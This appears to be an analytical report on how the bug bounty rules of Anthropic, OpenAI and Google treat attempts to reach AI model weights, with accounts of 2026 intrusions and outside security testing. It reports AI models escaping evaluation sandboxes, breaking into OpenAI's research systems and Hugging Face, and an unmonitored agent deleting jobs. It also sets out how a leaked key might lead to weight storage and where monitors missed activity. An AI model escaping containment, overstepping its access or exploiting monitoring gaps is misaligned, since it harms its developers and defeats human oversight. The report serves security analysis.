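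| When to stop | After the minimum proof | On reaching confidential data | Report as soon as a potential problem appears |
| Data seen on the way | Report the access and keep nothing | Report it and delete all copies | Never try to access anyone else's data |
| Software run by suppliers | $100, at Anthropic's discretion, if a third party makes the fix | OpenAI's confidential information exposed through suppliers is in scope | No testing; $100 to $500 if Google configured it wrongly |
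| Impact the tester did not explore | Not mentioned | Reward may change with likelihood or impact | Panel considers the maximum impact |

The rules would usually stop a tester at about the same place. Anthropic's limit depends on how much the tester has already proved, while OpenAI's 2023 limit depended on what kind of data the tester saw. Google has no detailed clause about its own secrets. It relies on the instruction to report early and on a general rule that testing must not compromise "any data that is not your own", which includes model weights.

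### Business software from other firms

Rented business software can matter to the security of the weights because engineers sometimes leave passwords and keys in task descriptions or support tickets. Of the three companies, only OpenAI has had a target group for such software in its published rules, which it called "third-party corporate targets".

The group covered confidential OpenAI information that other companies' services might expose. Naraine lists OpenAI's examples of qualifying suppliers: Google Workspace, Asana, Trello, Jira, Monday.com, Zendesk, Salesforce and Stripe. Together, these products handle documents, task lists, customer support, sales and payments, so an attacker who could read all of OpenAI's accounts there would learn a lot about who works on what.

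Despite the name, the targets are probably OpenAI's own accounts with its suppliers, not the suppliers themselves. TechTarget described them as corporate accounts belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI can authorize researchers to test its own Trello boards, but not to break into the servers of the company that makes Trello. OpenAI also excluded logging in with an employee's leaked password and tricking an employee into sharing one. That leaves mostly information that OpenAI has exposed by mistake, such as a task board that anyone with the link can read.

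OpenAI offered to pay researchers who found its confidential information exposed, but it also told them not to access confidential information. A researcher could sensibly follow both rules by reading just enough to see whose board it is, then stopping and reporting it. Searching the board for passwords would break the rules. The group dates from April 2023, and OpenAI may have changed or dropped it since.

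A breach in November 2025 showed how little a bounty of this kind can do about attacks on suppliers. According to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025), an intrusion at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, began with a fraudulent text message. It exposed limited profile data on some users of OpenAI's API but did not affect OpenAI's own systems. Because the data included names and email addresses, OpenAI warned customers to expect convincing phishing messages. The 2023 bounty rules excluded social engineering, so no bounty hunter could have tested for this kind of attack under them. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the exposed data concerned its customers and gave no access to its model weights.

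Anthropic and Google give researchers less reason to look at suppliers. Anthropic's old disclosure program excluded suppliers' systems, even those under an Anthropic domain, and referred researchers to the supplier. The current bounty policy has no equivalent clause, but under it Anthropic may pay $100 for a vulnerability that a third party fixes after Anthropic coordinates the repair. A researcher who came across a supplier's flaw could therefore report it through Anthropic and might be paid. This provision doesn't authorize anyone to search for such flaws, and few skilled people would do so for $100.

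### A key that might open weight storage

Suppose each company had a public product with the same flaw, which lets a certain kind of request retrieve any file on the product's server. One file holds the settings of a program that runs on the server, including the key the program uses to log in to the company's internal storage. A label beside the key suggests that the storage contains models.

All three companies allow a researcher to find the flaw, as long as the product is in scope and the researcher works from a test account. Retrieving one file is enough to prove the flaw exists. A careful researcher would choose a file that exists on every server and reveals nothing sensitive, such as the one with the machine's name. That file gives the researcher the minimum proof that Anthropic asks for, and Google's instruction to report a potential problem on discovery applies at about the same point.

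A thief would open the settings file next. A researcher testing Anthropic may not do so on purpose, because the first file already proved the flaw. If the researcher opens it by accident, the policy still protects them, but they must mention the access in the report and may not keep a copy of the key. They can tell Anthropic where the key is so that its staff can look. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a researcher who saw the key would have had to stop testing, report it and delete any copies, since a key to internal storage is surely confidential data.

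Google's position on the settings file is less clear. Its general rules of February 2025 offer a reward for unrestricted access to a server's files, and a researcher has to demonstrate that access. The rules don't require the researcher to avoid reading a Google password that appears in the process, but Google clearly wants the report at this point.

The researcher now has a key, or at least knows where one is, and may want to test whether it works. Anthropic doesn't allow this, because it forbids using data obtained through a flaw. Two of OpenAI's 2023 rules each blocked it, one by banning the use of confidential data and the other by excluding attacks with leaked credentials. Google's rules don't mention trying a key, but they tell researchers to "only ever target your own accounts", and the account behind this key is Google's. The Cloud program's more recent rule that a researcher who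 gets inside Borg must stop at once also suggests that trying the key is not allowed.

Some storage services allow a gentler test, in which the tester checks which account a key belongs to without opening any files. This would do no damage, but it still means logging in with someone else's key, which the same rules forbid.

The researcher could also ask for permission, though in practice this would not help much. OpenAI's 2023 rules let researchers interact with accounts other than their own if they had "explicit permission", and Anthropic has an address for questions about whether research fits its policy. But asking about the key would tell the company that it had leaked, and a competent security team would cancel the key before replying.

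So the researcher can show that outsiders could read files on a public server, and perhaps that one of the files contained a key, but not that the key opened anything. The key might have expired, or it might open only a folder of logs. The storage might refuse connections from outside the company's network, in which case an attacker would first need to control a machine inside it. Or the key might give access to the weights, but using it might set off an alarm within a minute. The company will probably tell the researcher that it has fixed the flaw, but it need not say which of these was true.

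Google Cloud's program does pay for something like the second link, in a different setting. Under its March 2025 rules, the rewarded flaws include impersonation of sensitive service accounts (the logins that programs use) and "lateral movement" (getting from one system to another). These flaws earned up to $20,000 if the attacker could change data or settings, and up to $13,337 for read access to a whole project. Google lowers the reward if the attack depends on sensitive information obtained other than through the flaw itself, so using a key that the flaw exposed would not lower it.

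But the researcher has to demonstrate all this on accounts and projects they control, for example by renting two projects and breaking from one into the other. Such a test shows whether Google's Cloud product keeps customers apart. The result applies to Google's own weights only to the extent that the same controls protect them, and outsiders don't know to what extent they do.

### Whether the companies follow the path themselves

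A company can reasonably reply that it does not need the researcher to try the key. Its own engineers can look up what the key opens, probably within minutes, without an outsider handling a copy of the weights. If the company then pays according to what its engineers find, the researcher loses nothing by stopping. This reply is a good answer about what the key could open, since the permission settings contain most of that information.

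Google comes closest to saying that it works this way. In both sets of 2025 rules, it promises that the panel will consider the maximum impact. It also says that it routinely pays more for well-written reports from people who "couldn't fully analyze the impact", and that the panel will reconsider a reward if it receives new information, such as a chain of bugs.

The most natural way to reconcile this with Google's statement that it disregards potential impact is that the researcher must describe a plausible attack, and the panel then works out how bad it could have been. In the example, a researcher who reports only that the file contains a key might do poorly, but explaining what the label suggests and what a thief could do with the key would give the panel something to check.

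If Google's engineers found that the key let an attacker run code on the server, the panel could presumably pay the rate for running code, which is $25,000 higher than the rate for reading files on a normal Google application. Google's table has no amount for a key that gives access to model weights, so the panel would have to use its discretion.

OpenAI makes part of the same commitment. In its November 2025 policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI says that its security team will investigate each report to "determine its impact and severity". That could well include checking where a key leads. But OpenAI doesn't promise to base the reward on the result, and refers instead to the bounty's rules and its own discretion. Under the 2023 rules, as Paganini quotes them, OpenAI might change a reward because of "likelihood or impact". This would allow an increase for a key that turned out to matter, but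 the quoted passage elaborates only on downgrades, for which the researcher would receive a detailed explanation.

Anthropic promises less. Its policy commits it to evaluating a report promptly, confirming whether the flaw exists and taking steps to fix it. Anthropic does not commit to investigating how far an attacker could have gone, or to considering unexplored impact when it sets the payment. Its engineers very likely do investigate, because any security team that learned of a leaked storage key would want to know what the key opened. But a researcher has no written assurance that stopping will not reduce the reward.

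The reply also assumes that the report reaches the company's engineers, but some reports don't. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a flaw in the page where developers view records of their API use. An attacker who planted text in a data source could use the flaw to steal data from applications built on OpenAI's models. PromptArmor reported the flaw and followed up four times, but the report was closed as "Not applicable". OpenAI later explained that Bugcrowd had handled the report and that OpenAI had not seen it. After PromptArmor published its account, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and began working on a fix.

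That is one case, and the flaw had nothing to do with weights. But an outside reviewer could misjudge a report about a key of uncertain value, since they may have no way to look up what the key gives access to. Google says its security engineers triage reports, which should make this mistake less likely there.

Looking up a key's permissions shows what the key is allowed to do, but not whether anyone would notice an outsider using it. To find that out, someone has to use the key and see whether it triggers an alert. The company can have its own staff or a hired team do this, and it can keep the result private.

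The researcher may never hear how serious the discovery was. OpenAI says it will share progress when there is "noteworthy information to share, as appropriate", and Anthropic promises its best efforts to keep researchers updated. Publishing the finding might reveal more, but the companies control when that happens. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reports that OpenAI's 2023 rules required researchers to keep findings confidential until its security team released them, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. TechTarget reported a stricter rule, a complete ban on disclosure. Even with permission to publish, the researcher could describe only the flaw in the public product and the label beside the key.

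## Two intrusions of 2026 set against the rules

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems while testing under Anthropic's bug bounty. Six months earlier, people without permission had used Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the general public, through an Anthropic vendor's environment. Both intrusions involved other firms' systems, which bounty rules hardly cover. Neither is known to have reached any model weights.

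### What Cathedral reached

Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and companies. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, founded it only months before the test, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and broke the story on October 26.

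*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest account of the draft outside the Post. Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems, through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models.

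Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which it said held business contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach its source code, model weights, or customers' messages with its models. It closed the access paths, informed federal officials, and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it.

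The two companies agree that the intrusion happened through outside software, and they roughly agree on which departments it affected. Only Anthropic has made the statement about weights, but the published accounts of Cathedral's draft don't contradict it, and Cathedral would have had a strong reason to mention weights if it had found them.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the suppliers' products. This is compatible with Cathedral's figure of 12 hours if that figure covers only the successful search. The failed attempts would then be modest evidence that Anthropic's own software is harder to break into than the products it rents. But a few days is short compared with the months that a foreign intelligence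 service could spend, and only Anthropic has described the failed attempts.

### What the monitoring caught

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access "the same day". That could mean the day of the first alert, in which case Anthropic's staff reacted quickly, or the day of Cathedral's report, in which case the alert alone may not have led anyone to stop the agents.

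The word "some" also implies that the agents did other things without setting off an alarm. Even a same-day response leaves an intruder time to copy small files such as salary lists and chat logs, and it could come too late to stop a theft of weights over a fast connection. Anthropic may well watch its weight systems more closely than its sales software, but the Cathedral case provides no evidence of this.

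Anthropic has found no sign that anyone other than Cathedral exploited the flaws. Some of the relevant records are probably in the suppliers' logs, so the strength of this finding depends partly on what the suppliers kept and shared. Cathedral has not named the suppliers, for security reasons.

### The dispute

In its draft, Cathedral describes how the defenses around the country's most vulnerable technology lag seriously behind new methods of attack. It argues that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger even the most advanced organizations' infrastructure, and that American companies should take this as a warning.

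Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated what the findings mean for national security. It also accuses Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules and of not truthfully disclosing everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. Its spokesperson declined to comment further, according to 凤凰网.

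Cathedral has defended itself against the charge that it went too far, but not against the charge that it left things out of its report. The second charge is probably more serious for Anthropic's engineers, who have to work out what was exposed after an intrusion. If the intruder's account is incomplete, they have to rely on their own logs, which Anthropic says flagged only part of the activity. Outsiders cannot settle either charge, because the published accounts do not specify which rules Anthropic thinks Cathedral broke or what it thinks Cathedral omitted. Chowdhary notes that Cathedral's report was still a draft.

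The Post asked Alex Stamos to review the report. Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition and former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. In Stamos's view, many companies struggle with the risk from outside applications that connect to their systems, but the findings exposed shortcomings in how Anthropic manages its suppliers, and Anthropic could have done better.

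Stamos's assessment is the most useful outside judgment on the case. It supports Cathedral's claim that the flaws mattered, but draws milder conclusions from them than Cathedral's draft does. Stamos could not have checked whether Cathedral's report was complete just by reading it, so the assessment does little to settle Anthropic's complaint. Cognition also sells a coding agent that competes with Anthropic's.

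Both companies have a lot at stake. A successful break-in at a famous AI company is valuable publicity for Cathedral, which has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion and recently signed cybersecurity contracts with three federal agencies. Its co-founder Gavin Kliger was previously chief data officer at the Pentagon and took part in official exercises on what would happen if a foreign power obtained the research of leading AI developers. People familiar with the matter said Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security problems these developers face. Anthropic needs customers and governments to trust it with sensitive work.

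An anonymous senior Trump administration official said the report had circulated in the government and raised national security concerns. According to Tangermann, the official argued that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. The argument is reasonable for business software. A state could also bribe employees or send them deceptive messages, which bounty hunters are not allowed to do. But this does not show that a state could get from that software to the weights, and the official's government is hardly neutral. It is working with Cathedral on exercises about AI conflicts, and earlier in 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic from federal systems after the company refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

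### Cathedral's steps under Anthropic's policy

The accounts differ on which program Cathedral was using. 凤凰网 calls it a bug bounty and Chowdhary calls it an authorized vulnerability disclosure program. Anthropic had closed its disclosure program to new reports in May, so the bounty is more likely. Separately, Anthropic says in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* that a Responsible Disclosure Policy governs reports from outside researchers.

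The table assumes that the bounty policy of May 7, 2026 still applied in October.

| Step | Position under the policy |
|---|---|
| Testing Anthropic's own software | Invited, for listed targets |
| Running AI agents to do it | Acceptable only if they do not generate substantial traffic |
| Searching suppliers' software for flaws | Not invited |
| Reporting those flaws to Anthropic | Reportable, possibly for $100 |
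| Entering Anthropic's accounts with a supplier | Forbidden if it compromises an account that is not the tester's own |
| Reading transcripts, salaries and Slack messages | Forbidden, unless the tester came across them inadvertently |
| Making the findings public | Only with Anthropic's written confirmation |

If Anthropic describes it correctly, Cathedral's days of work on Anthropic's own software were what the bounty is for. Cathedral left the invited targets when it switched to suppliers' products, and only the suppliers could have authorized attacks on their servers. Cathedral says it notified them of the flaws, but that is not the same as asking them beforehand.

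Cathedral has a better argument if the weakness was in how Anthropic set up or connected the software. Anthropic is responsible for fixing a misconfigured account, and a researcher could reasonably count one as part of the "infrastructure" that the company says its bounty covers. Stamos's comments about connected applications suggest that the setup was at least part of the problem. But the published accounts describe flaws that suppliers had to repair, so there were evidently weaknesses in the software itself too.

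It is harder to judge whether Cathedral read too much. Someone who opens a chat program to see whether a login works will see messages, and Anthropic's policy allows for inadvertent access. Flaws in different products might also each need their own proof, which could explain why Cathedral entered several departments' systems. But a list of file names is usually enough to prove access to a folder of meeting transcripts. The policy calls for the minimum proof, and details of salaries and job offers seem to go beyond that unless they were on the first screen the agents opened.

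AI agents make this limit harder to keep. A person can stop after the first confidential line, but an agent may open hundreds of records before its operator looks at the results. The operator can tell the agent to record only file names, or restrict what it can open, and Cathedral may have done so. The only way to test Cathedral's claim of minimal access is to check it against the agents' logs.

Cathedral could probably have shown the suppliers' flaws without touching Anthropic's data. With a supplier's permission, a researcher can open two accounts of their own, demonstrate the flaw between them and then warn the supplier's customers. Such a test would have led to the same repairs, but it would not have revealed what Anthropic keeps in those systems or how its monitoring reacts to an intruder, which are the parts of the case that attracted attention.

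OpenAI's 2023 rules were more open to reports about suppliers, but Cathedral would still have faced much the same question about how much it read.

### From personnel files to model weights

Cathedral completed the first stage of the route through corporate systems, and what it found there could help with the next. Salary and job-offer records can identify the people who work on the most advanced models, and meeting transcripts show how colleagues talk to one another, which helps in writing a convincing message to one of them. Slack conversations about models might mention project names or file locations. No published account says Cathedral's agents found passwords or keys.

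The most important unknown is what the IT systems were. An "IT system" could be a queue of requests for new laptops, which would leave an intruder far from the weights. It could also be the directory that controls which employees can log in to what. Control of that directory could bring an intruder quite close to the weights, because the researchers who load checkpoints have accounts too. Anthropic says only that the access was limited, which fits a system like the laptop queue better.

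A well-designed network keeps the weights apart from all of this, with separate logins and machines that refuse connections from the office network. Anthropic may have built its network that way, which could explain why Cathedral did not reach the weights, but Cathedral may also have stopped before trying.

An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September 2026 had complained about the company's reliance on ordinary business software, and wrote on X that technology of this kind should not start in a private company's Slack workspace. Replacing Slack might reduce the number of outside firms whose mistakes can expose Anthropic, but staff would still need some way to discuss their work, and an intruder would look there instead.

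Small teams of outsiders have broken into both Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The two cases show that small teams with AI tools can now find serious flaws at companies with large security budgets.

### Mythos Preview

In the April 2026 case, by contrast, unauthorized users gained the ability to use Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organizations because it was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

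Using a model in this way leaves its weights on the server. Anthropic could therefore cut off the unauthorized users' access to Mythos Preview, which it could not have done if they had copied the files.

Unauthorized use can still do lasting damage. If someone gets a model to find a flaw in widely used software, they can still use the flaw after the account is closed. The developer also has to notice the misuse before it can close the account, and requests from a vendor's account may look like the vendor's normal work.

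How close the users were to the weights depends on what the vendor did for Anthropic. A contractor that tests a model or labels its answers needs only a login, so an intruder there gets only the access that login gives. A cloud provider that runs the model has the weights on its machines, and an intruder who controls those machines might be able to copy them. The phrase "vendor's environment" could describe either. Being able to query the model is not evidence of access to the machines that hold the weights, since every paying customer of an AI company can query its public models.

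None of the three companies invited anyone to do this through its public bounty. Anthropic's rules forbid compromising other people's accounts. If someone with legitimate access at the vendor helped, the exclusion for compromises involving an insider would also apply. An outsider who noticed that the vendor's environment was open could have reported it to Anthropic, and should have done so without sending the model any prompts.

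OpenAI's 2023 list of accepted flaws included running queries on private models, so a researcher who found a similar flaw in OpenAI's own API might have earned a reward. But that category did not permit entering a vendor's systems or using a vendor's login.

A later risk report from Anthropic also mentions an incident involving a vendor. It could be the same event, but AI developers give many outside firms some form of access, so a vendor's involvement is not enough to identify it. A reader would need at least a matching date and model to treat the two as one. Two separate failures at vendors within a few months would be a stronger sign of weak control over suppliers than one failure described twice.

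## Contractors, government bodies and others given closer access

Some outsiders have much closer access to the companies' internal systems than the public bounties allow. OpenAI has hired a security firm to attack its networks, and auditors assess Anthropic's security measures. Outside researchers have spent weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that both companies use to monitor their own AI agents. Some of this work may have involved systems that hold model weights, but no known public account describes an outsider trying to reach or copy the weights.

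Most of the outside access that the three companies have announced is for testing models rather than the defenses around them. People who test a model send it requests and study its answers, usually from their own offices. Testing the defenses involves trying to get into the company's machines, or trying to do something there that its staff should notice.

### Hired attackers

In March 2025, OpenAI said that SpecterOps was continuously assessing its security through realistic simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments. This is still the clearest public statement about outside testers attacking internal systems.

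"Production" normally means the machines that serve customers. At OpenAI these should include inference servers, and "cloud" could include the storage for checkpoints. SpecterOps may therefore have had permission to try to reach the weights. But OpenAI did not mention weights or say how far the testers could go once inside.

The work is less likely to have covered the training clusters. The 2025 list does not mention "research environments", the term OpenAI has used in 2026 for the places where it trains and evaluates models. But the word "including" comes before the list, so OpenAI may have left some environments out.

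A hired tester can, if the contract allows it, try a leaked key that a bounty hunter would have to leave alone. Continuous testing also keeps the defenders from preparing for a particular week. The statement is good evidence that OpenAI paid someone to attack its internal systems, but OpenAI has published no results, so it doesn't show how well those systems held up. The statement is also more than 20 months old, and no later one is known to confirm that the arrangement continues.

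OpenAI described another group of hired testers in December 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company as saying their job is "to try to bypass all of our defenses". They were probably attacking the safeguards against misuse of its models, although "all of our defenses" would literally include those around the weights. OpenAI was describing how it prevents misuse, for example by training models to refuse harmful requests and blocking dangerous output.

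Neither Anthropic nor Google is known to have made an equivalent statement. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic devotes an appendix to the security of its weights but names no outside firm hired to attack them. Either company could have hired one without announcing it, since such contracts are usually confidential.

### Investigators after a break-in

The security company CrowdStrike also examined OpenAI's research systems after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) brought in CrowdStrike and other outside advisers to check its understanding of what the models had done inside its own network and elsewhere.

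This is the only known case in which one of the three companies named an outside firm that examined events inside its research network. CrowdStrike's task was to help establish what had happened. Such an investigation can reveal the weaknesses an intruder used, but it does not test other routes into the network.

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, 2026. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a separate report on the models' behavior. CrowdStrike is not known to have published its own findings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI lists "further controlling access to model weights" among its responses. This suggests OpenAI had come to see its earlier controls as too loose, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the company has tested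 the new ones.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had already paused part of its training for two weeks while it "hardened and red-teamed" its research environments, but not who did the red-teaming. OpenAI planned to have its own models continuously test the boundaries between its systems, and said only that it intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that by late August, OpenAI's models were searching its systems for configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections. This testing could be quite relevant to the weights, since an excessive permission could let an intruder read a checkpoint, but OpenAI does it itself.

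### Security auditors

Anthropic has said more than the other two companies about how it protects its weights. The February appendix lists ten controls, which the company applies to models that need its ASL-3 protections, the stronger of its two current tiers. Four of them would matter directly to someone trying to copy the files:

- Limits on outgoing bandwidth make it slower and easier to notice when someone moves several terabytes out.
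- A second employee must approve each request for access to the weights.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights.
- Sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved network locations, even if the sender has valid credentials.

The last control is meant to stop a thief from using a stolen key on their own computer. An auditor or a hired tester could check whether it works.

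Anthropic (2025) says that independent assessors evaluate how effective its cybersecurity measures are. It makes their attestations available on its Trust Center, a website for compliance documents, but doesn't name the assessors or say whether they examined the systems that hold weights. In the February appendix, Anthropic says it has tried to "broadly align" its security program with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which is weaker than passing an audit against them. It does hold a certificate for ISO 42001, but that standard covers how an organization manages AI in general.

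Audits also test different things than simulated attacks do. To check the rule on second approvals, an auditor might take a sample of access requests and confirm that another employee approved each one. This would show that staff follow the procedure, but not whether an intruder could reach the files without making a request. Although some audits use the results of break-in tests, Anthropic has not said that any tester tried to take the weights.

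A successful audit would also show only that the protections work as Anthropic designed them to. Anthropic does not design ASL-3 protections to stop state attackers with new methods or "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says that no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers. The August version of the appendix redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so the public cannot tell which controls have known weaknesses, though an auditor might have read the caveats.

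Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The trust had not done so by mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Google very likely has security auditors too, because a cloud provider's business customers expect them. OpenAI also sells to large organizations that would ask for audit reports. But no public audit of either company is known to cover model weights specifically.

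### Government institutes

The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both work with the companies under voluntary agreements.

In July 2025, CAISI ran the government test that most resembled an ordinary break-in. It attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a remote computer to browse the web and carry out tasks. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two new software vulnerabilities but first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and pose as the user on websites they had logged into.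 OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI tested some of OpenAI's servers as well as a model. But the computer in a ChatGPT Agent session runs a browser and other tools, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it stores weights or that CAISI tried to move from it into the company's network. The test resembled excellent bounty work, but with early access and more help from the company.

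AISI had deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned AISI's accounts. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI made changes in response to some of them. This was far more access than a member of the public could get, and it made the testing more efficient. But the testing was meant to find jailbreaks, which do not give access to the weight files.

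The institutes' descriptions can sound broader than their work, because they seem to use "systems" to mean models, their safeguards and the products built on them, rather than the companies' internal networks. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify "security issues with their advanced AI systems". AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* similarly refers to system vulnerabilities.

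When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given AISI early access and obtained independent assessments from outside firms, including Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google joined the American program in May 2026, along with Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before their public release, and that the government had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that companies also supply versions with reduced guardrails. teiss' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, as an example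 of what CAISI tests.

Some of these evaluations test a model's own hacking ability. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that under a voluntary framework the White House completed in the summer of 2026, developers could give federal agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days. The agencies would measure how well the models find software flaws or help with cyberattacks. Private partners also run such tests for OpenAI, some of them with lowered safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). A high score would be a reason to protect a model's weights more carefully, but these tests don't measure how well the company protects them now.

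As of August 2025, Anthropic ran its internal evaluations on its own infrastructure and gave outside evaluators access through its API. An evaluator using the API has much the same access as a customer, though possibly to a less restricted model.

Government agencies could also test a company's network in secret, and neither side would have much reason to announce it. The agreements that have become public do not describe such tests.

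### Outside reviewers

METR has had closer access to the companies' internal defenses than the government institutes have. METR says that in early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's "internal agent monitoring and security systems" and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August, according to rud.is. In October, METR described a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents for misbehavior.

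These two tests are the best public evidence that the companies will let outsiders attack internal defenses and publish an account of it. Outsiders also found flaws in those defenses that the companies had missed. METR's short descriptions do not mention weights, and the monitoring is mainly meant to catch AI agents that misbehave. It could still help protect the weights, because an agent working with a researcher's permissions might be able to copy a checkpoint. But it would probably not cover a person who stole a researcher's login and never used an agent.

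Gaps in coverage can matter as much as flaws in the monitor. Rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the additional agents that the first one started. One of these agents deleted many computing jobs, which is how Anthropic discovered the problem. An agent that quietly copied files might have gone unnoticed for longer. Whether the cluster's sensitive resources included model weights is not public.

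METR's other work at the companies is mostly about models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes this access as deeper than in earlier projects.

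METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, using evidence that the public cannot see. For a review published in October 2025, METR (2025) received an unredacted report, a draft internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) also assesses Anthropic's five redactions, including whether the hidden text was important to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

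A reviewer could also read the six hidden caveats in the appendix on weight security and tell the public whether they are serious. METR's two published reviews of the August report cover only the sections on misalignment and automated research. A review of the appendix would rely mostly on documents and interviews, so it could establish that Anthropic had described its controls honestly, but not that those controls would stop a skilled intruder.

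Attackers also target reviewers with closer access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure systematically. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

### Contractors who use the models

The largest group of outsiders with special access to Anthropic's models provides human feedback rather than testing security. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people rated or conversed with models on the platforms the company used to collect this feedback. Outside vendors vetted them.

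In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in one of these platforms to obtain an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. This is very probably the same event as the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment, since the month, the model and the vendor's involvement all match. If so, the intruders could query the model but were not on the machines that ran it. Anthropic said nobody reached the weights.

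The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and then cut off the access within 90 minutes. The misuse had gone on for some time before the tip.

### Anthropic's tests of its own defenses

Anthropic has described some of its most relevant work as internal. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other projects, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work. Most teams had done so by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026).

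One result was that Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that an account has all the time, so an intruder who takes over such an account can open the files immediately, without making a request that somebody might question. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a thief would need to find or create an exception before sending anything out. Both changes should make theft harder, but Anthropic did not say how many accounts had standing access before or after the cut, so it is impossible to judge the size of the improvement.

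Anthropic has also used its own models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes where models run code during training and testing. After it emerged in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems during outside evaluations, Anthropic had unreleased models try to escape the software that isolates those environments. It also searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

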